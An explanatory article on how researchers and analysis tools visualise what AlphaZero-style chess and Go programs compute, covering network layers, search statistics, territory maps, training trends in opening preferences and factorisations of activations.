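# Visualising what AlphaZero represents and which moves it considers in chess and Go

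## What is there inside AlphaZero to look at?

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, an AI company in London, presented in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games and drew the other 72.

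Stockfish at the time scored a position with a formula that people had written and tuned. It gave points for an extra pawn, a safe king and many other features, and anyone could read the list in the source code. AlphaZero has no such list. Its knowledge is in a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, were set in training. A chess player can't learn anything by reading the parameters, so researchers draw pictures. Some show the numbers that the network computes on the way from a position to an answer, and others show the moves that the program considers before it plays one.

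AlphaZero has two parts, a network and a Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and returns a policy (a probability for each possible next move) and a value (a single number estimating how the game will end). The search uses both to choose which continuations to try, and counts how often it visits each move. AlphaZero normally plays the most visited move. A picture of the network's insides usually covers a single position, but one decision in the 2017 chess match could rest on nearly five million, because AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute for each move.

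### From a position to a policy and a value

The network works on grids of numbers the size of the board. For chess, twelve grids mark the pieces, one for each of the six piece types on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. Two more record whether the position has occurred before, since a threefold repetition is a draw. AlphaZero takes these fourteen grids for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. Seven more grids each repeat a single number on every square: the colour to move, the move count, four castling rights, and a count of moves without progress. The input is therefore 8 by 8 by 119.

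Go needs a smaller input than chess. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (October 2017), describes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. Its input is a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19. Eight show the player's own stones at the last eight time steps, eight show the opponent's, and one shows the colour to move. The input includes the history because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and the colour because the second player receives compensation points, called komi.

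In both games the sheets show the board from the perspective of the player to move, so they distinguish "own" from "opponent's" instead of White from Black. In chess the program turns the board around when Black is to move, and anyone drawing a picture has to turn it back. The input has no sheet for concepts such as king safety or territory, so if a layer of a chess network responds to pinned pawns, the network must have learned to find them during training.

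That computation consists mostly of convolutions. A convolution computes each new number from a 3-by-3 patch of the sheets below it. For the number at e4, it takes the values on e4 and the eight surrounding squares in every sheet, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. It uses the same weights for every other square. Each set of weights is called a filter and produces one new sheet, called a channel. AlphaZero applies 256 filters, so the 119 input sheets become 256 channels, each still 8 by 8.

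From there the network repeats one building block, the residual block. It performs two more convolutions, adds the result to an untouched copy of what came in, and replaces negative totals with zero:

output = max(0, input + g(input))

where g stands for the two convolutions with some rescaling. The copy matters for anyone who wants to look inside. A channel that marks enemy pawns in an early layer can go on marking them to the end, unless a later block writes over it.

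The best-studied AlphaZero chess network comes from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), by a team from DeepMind and Google Brain with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The team trained new networks to the same design as the one that beat Stockfish, but for a million steps instead of 700,000. Each network has 20 layers of 8 by 8 by 256, which gives 16,384 activations (the numbers a layer computes for a given position) per layer. AlphaGo Zero has either 19 or 39 residual blocks after the first convolution, depending on the version, and each of its layers has 92,416 activations because the Go board is larger.

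The last layer feeds two small output stages, called heads. The value head outputs one number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), with draws at 0 in chess. In chess, the policy head outputs another stack of sheets, 8 by 8 by 73. The square gives the location of the piece to move, and the sheet gives the type of move. There are 56 sheets for queen-like moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight for knight moves and nine for promoting a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook. Most of the 4,672 entries are illegal moves in any given position, so the program sets those to zero and rescales the rest. AlphaGo Zero's policy is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 intersections and one for passing.

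### Why the policy imitates a search

Training begins with random parameters. The program plays games against itself, running a search of 800 simulations before every move in AlphaZero's case, and stores three things for each position: the position, the share of visits that each move received, and the eventual result of the game. The network then adjusts its parameters to reduce a penalty, or loss, which Silver and colleagues write as

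l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value v with the actual result z. The second term, a sum over the moves a, is smallest when the policy p matches the visit shares π. The last term penalises large parameters θ. AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games of this kind, using its latest parameters to generate each new game.

Suppose the policy gives a quiet rook move a probability of 10 per cent, and the search uses 600 of its 800 simulations on that move. The target for the move is now 75 per cent, and the update shifts the policy towards it. The next search starts from a better policy, so it gets further with the same number of simulations and produces a better target.

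The scheme works because a search usually picks much stronger moves than the policy that guides it. Silver and colleagues measured the gap for the large version of AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. It was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network simply played its policy's top move.

So the policy is an estimate, made in one pass through the layers, of what hundreds of simulations would find. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) point out in the journal version of their paper that the move the policy rates highest is not necessarily the one AlphaZero plays after searching, although training keeps moving the policy towards the search's choice. Pictures of the policy and of the visit counts can therefore differ for the same position without either being wrong.

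This training loop uses no human games, and the loss doesn't reward thinking like a human. That is a large part of why people find it interesting when a human concept appears inside AlphaZero.

### Drawing the layers on a board

Every channel in every layer of the chess network is an 8-by-8 grid, so we can lay it over the board and colour each square by its activation. If the highest activations are mostly on squares that an enemy bishop attacks, the channel may represent those attacks.

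The guess assumes that the number at e4 in layer 12 has something to do with e4. McGrath and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The design supports it, because every layer has the board's shape and the residual connections copy each number forward to the same square. But they note that the match is "not strictly enforced by the architecture".

The first convolution reaches one square in each direction, so a first-layer activation at e4 can depend only on e4 and its neighbours. Each residual block extends the reach by two squares. By about the fourth layer, an activation in one corner can depend on a piece in the opposite corner, and from then on the architecture does little to guarantee that an activation describes the square it sits on. The loss doesn't penalise the network for storing a fact about e4 at e5 and shifting it back later. Some facts, such as who is ahead in material,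 have no natural square, but the network still has to store them somewhere on the grid. A picture that lines up with the pieces is therefore evidence that activations correspond to their squares for that channel in that layer, while one that looks like noise may only mean that this correspondence fails there.

### The programs that stand in for AlphaZero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero's networks, so outsiders study open-source programs that follow the same method. Each program differs from AlphaZero in some way, which affects what we can conclude from visualising it.

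Leela Zero, a Go program from an online project that ran for several years, is the closest copy and follows AlphaGo Zero almost exactly. Its largest networks have 40 residual blocks. The one change is an eighteenth input sheet. AlphaGo Zero marks the colour to move with a single sheet, all ones for Black and all zeros for White, and convolutions treat the area beyond the edge of the board as zeros. The network can therefore detect the edge from a sheet of ones but not from a sheet of zeros, which slightly favours Black. Leela Zero uses two opposite sheets, so one of them is always all ones.

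ELF OpenGo is Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, and its network has 20 blocks of 256 channels. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) notes that ELF and Leela Zero networks can run in each other's engines, and that Leela Zero at various points trained on games from the stronger ELF networks. The two are not independent, so finding the same pattern in both is weaker evidence than it might seem.

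KataGo, Wu's own program, departs further from AlphaZero. As the 2020 paper describes it, KataGo surpassed ELF with about a fiftieth of the computation, partly by using Go-specific knowledge that AlphaZero does without. Its input includes sheets that mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder (liberties and ladders are defined below). It also has extra outputs that predict the final score and who will own each point. A picture of KataGo's territory predictions may be very useful to a Go player, but KataGo was trained to make those predictions, so the picture is not evidence that a network learns the concept without such training. At two or three points in the network, KataGo also takes the average and maximum of whole channels and adds the result back across the entire board, which deliberately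 mixes facts with no location into the board-shaped layers.

Some open chess models are very close to the network McGrath's team studied. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2024) uses models with an almost identical design but a smaller input, 8 by 8 by 21, which leaves out the game history. Most outside work, however, uses Leela Chess Zero (the chess counterpart of Leela Zero), which has since changed its architecture completely.

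Silver and colleagues noted in 2017 that convolutions suit Go better than chess. Go's rules are the same across the board and depend on adjacent points, whereas a queen can cross the chessboard in one move and the rules for pawns vary by rank. In 2022 Leela Chess Zero moved to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its transformers represent the position as 64 tokens, one for each square, where a token is a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how much information to pass to each square from each of the others, so it can travel from a1 to h8 in a single step.

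Switching from convolutional networks to transformers brought a large gain in strength. Matovic (2024), in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes the Leela team's estimate that the policy of BT4, then its strongest transformer, was nearly 300 Elo better than that of its best convolutional network, with fewer parameters. Monroe (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, reported outperforming AlphaZero with an eighth of the computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, replaced a convolutional network of 195 million parameters in the full engine with a transformer of 191 million and gained over 100 Elo. Versions of Leela that use transformers have won several online tournaments ahead of Stockfish. Findings about AlphaZero's convolutional layers still hold for those layers, but the strongest networks of this family no longer use that design.

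Giving each square its own token helps tie activations to squares, which Monroe and colleagues present as an advantage of the design, but a token can still hold information about other squares. Their policy head scores a move by combining the token of the square the piece leaves with the token of the square it lands on, so the relevant information has to be in those two tokens by the last layer. In the middle layers, attention can move information to any square's token. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) also describes a step that feeds the layout of the whole board into each square's token before the first layer, so each token in BT4 contains information about other squares from the start.

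The 2026 network was also trained differently from AlphaZero. It learned from a fixed set of games that an earlier Leela transformer had played with search, rather than from games it played itself. Like AlphaZero's, its policy imitates a search, but a different network guided that search.

### A few terms from chess and Go

Forks, pins and sacrifices recur in this research. In a fork, one piece attacks two or more others at once, such as a knight attacking a king and a rook. A pin holds a piece in place because moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it on the same line. A sacrifice gives up material on purpose for something worth more, often an attack on the king.

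In Go, players place stones on the intersections of the grid, and stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A liberty is an empty point next to a group. A group with no liberties comes off the board, and a group with one is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. An eye is an empty point or small empty area enclosed by a group. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe because the opponent can never fill both.

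In a ladder, the attacker puts a group in atari, the defender extends it to gain a second liberty, and the attacker takes that liberty away, with the moves repeating in a diagonal zigzag across the board. The defender loses the whole group if the chase reaches the edge, but usually escapes if it first runs into another of the defender's stones. The outcome can therefore depend on one stone fifteen lines away, which makes ladders hard for a network that passes information between neighbouring points. Silver and colleagues noted with surprise that AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them almost at once.

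### Kinds of picture

The table sorts the pictures by what goes into them. The first four kinds are older than the rest. Layer read-outs appear in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), which examines a 15-layer Leela transformer with 768 numbers for each square. The feature graph comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to BT4. In the third row, a concept is any property of a position that one can write as a function, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

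| Picture | What goes in | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Move display | The policy, or the visit counts and values from a search, for one position | Which moves does the program favour before searching, and which after? |
| Activation map | One channel of a layer, or a recurring combination of channels (a factor) | On which squares is this part of the network active? |
| Probe plot | Activations from many thousands of positions, with the value of a concept in each | How well can a small model predict the concept from this layer, at this point in training? |
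| Importance map | One position and a measure of how the output responds to each part of it | Which pieces, stones or squares affected the output most? |
| Layer read-out | The activations of a middle layer, sent straight to the output stage | Which move would come first if the network stopped here? |
| Feature graph | Sparse features (directions in the activations, few of them active at once) and their measured effects on one another | Through which squares and layers does information reach a given move? |

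## How can one see which moves it is weighing?

Most people who have looked inside a program like AlphaZero have done so through a move display. The display needs no access to the network's layers because it uses numbers the search already stores. For each move tried in a position, these are the prior P, the visit count n, and Q, the average value of the positions the search reached through that move.

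Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, laid these numbers out for a single decision by AlphaGo, the program from which AlphaGo Zero descends. The position comes from an informal game against Fan Hui, then the European champion, and the figure shows the board six times:

- the prior of each move, as a percentage
- the value network's estimate for the position after each move, before any search
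- Q for each move, averaged over the value network's estimates in the tree
- Q again, averaged over quick playouts to the end of the game (AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later dropped these)
- the share of simulations that each move received
- the expected continuation, or principal variation, which follows the most visited move at every step

On each board with statistics, an orange circle marks the highest number, so a reader can check whether the prior, the values and the visits are highest for the same move. Fan Hui played a different move from the one AlphaGo predicted, but said in his commentary after the game that he preferred the predicted move.

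Unlike AlphaZero's prior, AlphaGo's came from a network trained to predict human moves from 30 million positions, so it shows what an expert would probably play. The team also had a stronger policy, improved by self-play, but the policy trained on human moves worked better in the search. They suggest that people's choices cover several promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on one. A prior can therefore be a good shortlist for the search even when its top move is wrong.

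### How the search picks the next move to try

Each simulation starts from the current position and works its way down the tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of simulations that have already tried a move from this position, and c is a constant that sets how much the prior counts. Wu gives c as 1.1 for KataGo. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search stores the priors in the tree for later use and includes the value in the average of every move along the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves.

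The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely visited. It shrinks as n grows, so a move eventually needs a good Q to keep getting visits.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has run 100 simulations over three moves:

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.50 × 10 / 61 = 0.123 | 0.223 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.150 | 0.450 |
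| C | 0.45 | 36 | 0.05 | 1.5 × 0.45 × 10 / 37 = 0.182 | 0.232 |

A display sorted by visits would put A first with 60 per cent and B last with 4 per cent, but the search tries B next, by a wide margin.

This could happen if B's first three visits averaged 0.10 and the fourth found a winning tactic worth 0.90. If B's average then held at 0.30, the next hundred or so simulations would all go to B, and B would overtake A after 57 of them. But after only four visits, one more can change the average a lot. If the fifth visit found a refutation worth −0.80, B's Q would drop to 0.08 and the search would turn to C. Someone who saw only the visit counts at simulation 100 could not foresee either outcome.

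AlphaGo and AlphaZero nevertheless choose their move by visits, because a few lucky results can produce a high Q but not a high visit count. The match version of AlphaGo also kept searching when the most visited move and the move with the highest Q were different, as they are here.

Wu notes that if all moves had the same value, the visits would end up roughly proportional to the prior. When Q is equal everywhere, the search always picks the move with the largest P / (1 + n), which keeps that ratio about level across the moves. In the example, A, B and C would get about 50, 5 and 45 visits. So when the visit counts in a display look much like the priors, the search may have confirmed the policy's preferences or may have found no difference in value between the moves. The Q column helps to tell these cases apart.

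### The search drawn as a tree

A list of candidate moves doesn't show the replies to them. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) shows part of the search tree for a position from AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, drawn after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million. Each drawing shows the ten most visited positions as circles. The number in a circle is the position's estimated value for White, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the thickness of the border is proportional to the number of visits. During this search AlphaZero considered 30.c6, a pawn move to c6 on White's thirtieth turn, but it eventually played 30.d5.

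The series of drawings makes the figure useful because a reader can see the search come to favour a candidate move more or less. At the 60,000 positions a second that the 2018 paper reports for chess, the first drawing comes within two milliseconds and the last after about 17 seconds. Ten circles summarise 100 simulations reasonably well. After a million simulations, they leave out almost everything, including the many lines that the search tried briefly and gave up, so a move missing from the drawing may have had thousands of visits or none.

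Even a larger drawing of the tree wouldn't explain the values in it. A reader who wants to know why AlphaZero chose 30.d5 can follow the branches and compare the values at their ends, but the network outputs each value as a single number. The tree shows which positions the program expected and how thoroughly it checked them, but not whether a position scored well because of an exposed king, a passed pawn or something with no human name. Other methods are needed to find the pieces that mattered, or the layer at which a move first ranked highest.

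### What the analysis programs show

Anyone can now get these numbers on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Nibbler* (2019) introduced Nibbler as the first chess interface designed for that engine. Like Lizzie, an interface for Go programs, it draws several candidate moves on the board at once. For each move, it can also list the parts of the selection rule: the visit count (N), the prior (P), the average value (Q), the bonus (U) and the score (S). It can also show V, the network's own value for the position after the move, before the search has averaged anything.

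Nibbler can also split the value into chances of a win, a draw and a loss. This matters in chess because a value of zero can mean either a near-certain draw or a position that either side may win.

In *Anatomy of a blunder*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2021) used Nibbler to investigate a game that Leela lost to Stockfish in the final of an online engine championship that January. The trouble began with 78...Kh8, a king move by Black (the three dots mark a Black move). Sadler let his own copy of Leela examine the position for an hour and a half. Of the 64.2 million positions it searched, 63.5 million (98.9 per cent) came after 78...Kh8, and only about 0.1 per cent came after Stockfish's choice, 78...Rf4. The expected score for 78...Kh8 was 45.1 per cent, only slightly worse than even.

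The list of moves was sorted by number of visits. It looked unsorted to Sadler at first because the expected scores went up and down. The top move is not necessarily the one with the best expected score, and 98.9 per cent is not the probability that the move is right.

Two moves later Leela made the decisive mistake, 80...Bd7, after ten seconds and 1.8 million positions. White answered with a knight sacrifice, 81.Nf5. Sadler's copy had searched this move early but dropped it after about 16,000 positions because it found a plausible defence. The defence fails to 84.Qg5, which offers White's queen for nothing. Sadler attributes the oversight to the very low prior of such a move, since giving away a queen is nearly always bad. That fits the selection rule, in which a move with a tiny P gets almost no bonus until N is very large. His copy did find 81.Nf5 after 8.4 million positions, which the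 tournament machine could have reached in under a minute.

The reconstruction isn't exact, because Sadler ran a different version of Leela on slower hardware and assumed the two versions would behave alike. But it shows how a display can look very settled while the move that matters has hardly any visits. It also shows why later moves in the expected continuation are less reliable, since the first may have millions of visits behind it and the sixth only a few hundred.

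KaTrain is a popular interface for KataGo in Go. Its version 1.20.0 comes with KataGo 1.18.1, according to its release notes. The manual page, *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*, describes separate views for the moves that the search considered and for the policy alone. The search view colours each move by the number of points it is expected to lose and draws uncertain moves as small dots. Hovering over a move shows the expected continuation. The "equalize visits" command re-examines all the displayed moves with the same number of visits, which would give move B in the worked example a fair comparison with A.

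AutoGo, a Go program with a teaching mode, also shows both the value network's estimate after each top move and the value of the same move after search. A large gap between the two means that search changed the evaluation. A separate overlay shows how many moves deep the search went, so users can spot moves that have a good value but only a shallow search.

KataGo can also report the expected lead in points and a "human prior", both of which are fields in *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, a software package for working with its output. The human prior comes from a network that imitates human players, so it estimates how likely a human is to play each move, which the self-play prior does not.

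None of these additions protects against an error that the network and the search share. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game between an older KataGo network and a program trained specifically to beat it. The opponent opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent. An expert player on the team agreed that a strong human would have a large advantage in that position. KataGo then fell into a trap that, in the expert's view, a human would easily see, and its position collapsed. Someone watching the win rate could not have told that an estimate sensible against ordinary opponents was wrong against this one.

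The network behind a display also changes over time. KataGo now has transformer networks as well as the convolutional ones that Wu described in 2020. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the commercial analysis service switched to the strongest transformer while keeping the number of playouts the same, and that the new analysis misreads complicated fights less often. Because the screen looks the same as before, a screenshot is of little use as evidence unless it comes with the name of the network and the number of visits.

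### KataGo's map of territory

Besides moves, KataGo displays a forecast of who will own each intersection when the game ends. Under the rules it trains on, a player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. After each self-play game, training compares the forecast with the final owner of each intersection. Wu added this output because a win or loss alone gives the network little information to learn from. If a player loses by misjudging one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership forecast has large errors in that corner.

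The forum post *Predicted ownership heatmaps* shows maps from an early 15-block version, for positions with only a few stones in the corners. The brightest pink, under Black's stones, marks a probability of about 90 per cent that Black will own the point. The other 10 per cent makes sense this early, since Black may still lose a corner stone or give it up to gain something elsewhere.

A point that Black will own with probability p adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to Black's expected margin. Ten points at 60 per cent therefore add two points on average, as much as two points that Black is certain to keep. A large area of pale colour can thus matter as much as a small bright one, even though the bright one is easier to notice.

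A value of one half can mean that either player may win the point or that neither will own it, because Wu's training target for a shared point is also one half. The map also does not show which moves lead to the forecast. It is probably the easiest of these displays for a player to read, and it comes closest to giving a reason for a move, because comparing the maps before and after the move shows where on the board it is supposed to gain.

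### How the preferences form during training

The same numbers can also be tracked over the course of training. McGrath and colleagues saved AlphaZero's chess network every 1,000 training steps and recorded its policy's priors for well-known opening positions, without running a search.

They summarised White's first move by its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

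White has 20 legal first moves. An untrained network gives each a probability of about 5 per cent, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three separate runs. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves, which fell from 20 to about seven or eight.

In recorded human play, by contrast, first moves became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800 nearly everyone opened with 1.e4, the king's pawn, and the entropy of first moves was 0.33 bits, equivalent to 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves, at the top level. The early figure rests on only 135 surviving games. AlphaZero's policy learned from searches with deliberate randomness, which leaves some probability on every move, as McGrath and colleagues point out, so its final figure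 doesn't mean that it finds twice as many openings playable as grandmasters do.

Wu shows traces of training noise in KataGo's priors for Go. In self-play, KataGo and AlphaZero replace a quarter of the prior with random noise so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. Most of these moves are bad, but the policy still learns to imitate the search's visits to them. Wu changed KataGo's training to force some visits to such moves and then remove the surplus from the policy's target. He plotted the priors of two small networks, and the one trained without this change puts more probability on bad moves near the edges of the board. These moves are easy to see because the colour scale is logarithmic and goes down to 0.0002. A faint patch in a prior map may be left over from the noise, so it would be rash to treat it as something the network has learned about the position.

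In the chess runs, the priors stayed close to uniform for the first 25,000 training steps and then narrowed quickly. At first, the four standard replies to 1.e4 (c5, c6, e5 and e6) together had 20 per cent of the probability, as expected for four of the 20 legal moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, their share grew to 80 per cent. After 1.e4 e5, the policy began to favour both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, but soon dropped 2.d4. McGrath and colleagues place this narrowing just after the network learned what the pieces are worth, and note that the timing depends on the training settings, such as how often the self-play games switch to a newer network.

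Separate runs don't always settle on the same move. The Ruy Lopez is a very old opening that begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, when White's bishop attacks a knight. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, which challenges the bishop with a pawn. The alternative 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, had a reputation as slightly worse until Kramnik championed it. These are the priors of four networks that differ only in their random seed, each after a million steps:

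| Network | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Someone who had only the second network might report that AlphaZero rejects 3...a6, the opposite of what they would report from the first. According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major difference between the two replies in opening theory, so neither preference is a mistake, and a prior of 92.8 per cent can't mean that the move is that much better.

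The selection rule may explain how such a lopsided preference can arise between equally good moves. When two moves have the same Q, the visits follow the prior, and the policy then trains on those visits. Nothing in this loop pulls the probabilities back towards an even split, so a small early lead can last, and any slight difference in Q that arises during training will enlarge it. McGrath and colleagues don't test this explanation.

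The networks in runs 1 and 2 might disagree because they represent the position after 3.Bb5 differently, or they might compute nearly the same things about it and differ only in the last step, where the policy head turns them into a move. Both cases would produce the same table of priors, so one would have to compare the activations to tell them apart.

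## What do pictures of its activations on a chessboard show?

Comparing two training runs activation by activation would not work. Each run starts from different random parameters, so channel 40 in one network is unrelated to channel 40 in the other. Even a single network is hard to read directly, because showing everything it computes for one position takes 256 coloured boards for each of its 20 layers.

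Researchers can search the layers for a human idea, such as king safety, but this only finds ideas that somebody thought of searching for. McGrath and colleagues also tried two methods that need no list of ideas. Non-negative matrix factorisation summarises a layer's 256 channels as a few recurring patterns. Covariance analysis finds which pieces, on which squares, tend to go with a high value of a single activation. Both methods produce coloured chessboards that a person then has to interpret. The team called this part of the work preliminary in 2021, and the 2022 journal version describes the factorisation as "a first step toward unsupervised concept discovery".

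### Splitting a layer into factors

Researchers had already used non-negative matrix factorisation on image-recognition networks. For a chess network, it begins by rearranging a layer's activations into a table with one row for each square and one column for each channel. A single position gives 64 rows and 256 columns, and each row lists everything the layer holds at that square. The tables for many positions go on top of one another to make one long table, Z. An algorithm then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

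Z ≈ W × F

Each row of F is a factor, a fixed list of 256 numbers that gives the share of each channel in the pattern. W has a row for each square and a column for each factor, and its entries, the weights, give the amount of each factor on each square. The algorithm makes the sum of the squared differences between Z and W × F as small as it can without allowing negative numbers in W or F. To draw a factor for one position, we colour each of the 64 squares according to the factor's weight there.

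Here is a toy case with four squares and three channels. Factor A is (1, 0, 2) and factor B is (0, 3, 0).

| Square | Activations in the three channels | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 4) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

On square 3, adding A and B gives (1, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 0) = (1, 3, 2). The picture of A colours square 1 strongly and square 3 more lightly, while the picture of B colours squares 2 and 3 equally. In this example, channel 3 is always twice channel 1, so two pictures can replace three without losing information.

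The factors don't reproduce real activations exactly. If square 3 held (1, 3, 1) and the factors stayed the same, the best weights would be 0.6 and 1, which give (0.6, 3, 1.2). The pictures don't show the remaining difference.

Banning negative numbers makes the pictures easier to read because factors can then only add up. Otherwise, the algorithm could describe a square as a lot of factor A minus some of factor B, and B might cancel out a bright square on A's board. The ban also suits AlphaZero, whose residual blocks never output negative numbers.

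A darker square has more of the pattern than a paler square on the same factor's board, but shades can't be compared between different factors' boards. If we double factor A to (2, 0, 4) and halve its weights, the product is the same, so the scale of its weights is arbitrary.

McGrath and colleagues used 10,000 positions, which gives a table of 640,000 rows for each layer. They chose 36 factors per layer, so 36 weights replace the 256 activations on each square. They drew each of the 720 factors from the 20 layers for 50 positions, which makes 36,000 boards. Looking at every board for ten seconds would take 100 hours.

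### Four factors with a chess meaning

The paper shows four of the 720 factors. One marks diagonal moves available to the player whose turn it is, and another marks the opponent's diagonal moves. A third is stronger on squares that more of the opponent's pieces can move to. The last seems to mark good moves for the player whose turn it is.

The input sheets show only where the pieces stand, so the network must compute in its own layers where they can move. The factors for the opponent are more surprising, because the policy covers only the moves of the player whose turn it is, and the training loss doesn't require the network to list the replies. The network presumably computes them because the value of a move depends on how the opponent can reply. The study's probes, which predict human concepts from the activations, also recover some information about threats.

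The rules of chess fix what a map of diagonal moves, or a count of attackers, should look like in any position. A chess player can therefore cover the colours on one of the 50 boards, work out the correct pattern and compare. In a count of attackers, for example, d5 should be darker than e5 if two enemy pieces can reach d5 and only one can reach e5. If a factor matches the correct pattern on many boards, including boards that nobody had in mind when naming it, the match is hard to explain as a coincidence.

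The pictures show that the factor for good moves is present, but it cannot be checked against a known answer in the same way. One could compare its coloured squares with the moves the policy rates highest, or with the visit counts from a search, but agreement would not show whether the network uses the factor to choose a move. The factor might be a by-product of a choice made elsewhere in the layer. Removing it from the activations and running the rest of the network would help to distinguish the two, because the policy should change if it depends on the factor.

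### Why long moves take several layers

A bishop on a1 can move to h8 if the six squares between them are empty and h8 doesn't hold a piece of its own side. A program with the rules written in can check this with a short loop, but a convolutional network has to work it out in steps, because each filter covers only a 3-by-3 patch.

Suppose the whole diagonal is empty apart from the bishop. The first convolution can put a mark on b2 because a1 is next to it. The next can mark c3, since b2 is now marked and also empty. Each further convolution can carry the mark one square along, and each residual block contains two of them:

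| After | Farthest square the mark can reach |
|---|---|
| First convolution | b2 |
| Block 1 | d4 |
| Block 2 | f6 |
| Block 3 | h8 |

A piece in the way stops the mark from going any further. The network may not use exactly this procedure, but no procedure can be faster, because information from a1 can travel at most one square per convolution. A knight moves at most two squares in any direction, so the network could map all knight moves within the first block.

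A factor for diagonal moves in a very early layer should therefore include only the short moves, and complete diagonals should appear only a few layers later. This gives another way to check an interpretation of the pictures. If a factor after just one block seemed to mark h8 because of the bishop on a1, it would have to be responding to something else, such as a piece near h8 that often accompanies a bishop on a1.

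Diagonals grow from layer to layer because of the network's convolutional design. Leela Chess Zero's transformers can connect a1 and h8 in one step, so their activations may not show this growth.

### The public collection

McGrath and colleagues put all 720 factors online as an interactive visualisation. The site also has trees of opening moves that let readers compare human players' choices with AlphaZero's. Tom McGrath told the chess software and news company ChessBase that the factors are a puzzle whose answer sometimes becomes clear with a bit of thought. He said that "there are loads of factors we don't understand yet" and hoped others would work out what some of them mean.

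Unusually, a chess player can explore this collection without any programming. The journal paper gives a single Google storage address for it, last accessed on 3 November 2022, so readers may want to check that the address still works and save a copy of what they use. The collection is also a fixed set of results. A reader who suspects that a factor marks weak pawns can check the idea against the published positions but, without the network, can't test it on a new position or remove the factor to see which move the network would then choose.

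Someone with one of the open convolutional networks could do both, but they would first have to compute new factors, because a factor is a list of channel shares and another network's channels come in a different order. They could then use the published boards as a guide to what to look for.

### One activation at a time

A factor combines channels, so it may not show what a single channel does. In their other method, McGrath and colleagues measured how single activations, mostly those at the square e4, varied with the placement of the pieces over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games.

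The measure is covariance. Let x be 1 when a certain piece stands on a certain square and 0 when it doesn't, and let z be the activation. Because x is always 0 or 1, the covariance takes a simple form:

cov(z, x) = p × (average of z when x = 1 − average of z overall)

where p is the share of positions in which the piece stands on that square. Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 40 per cent of positions, and the activation averages 0.9 in those positions and 0.5 overall. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Repeating the sum for all 64 squares gives one board for knights, and the other piece types get boards of their own. Positive values show where a piece goes with a higher activation, and negative values show where it goes with a lower one.

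Some of the pictures show a local pattern, a particular arrangement of pieces on and around e4. Others show a type of move. For instance, if an activation at e4 detected knight moves, its knight board would light up on the eight squares from which a knight can jump to e4, and those squares would stay blank on its bishop board. Like the factors for diagonal moves, these pictures suggest that the network uses part of its early computation to work out where pieces can move.

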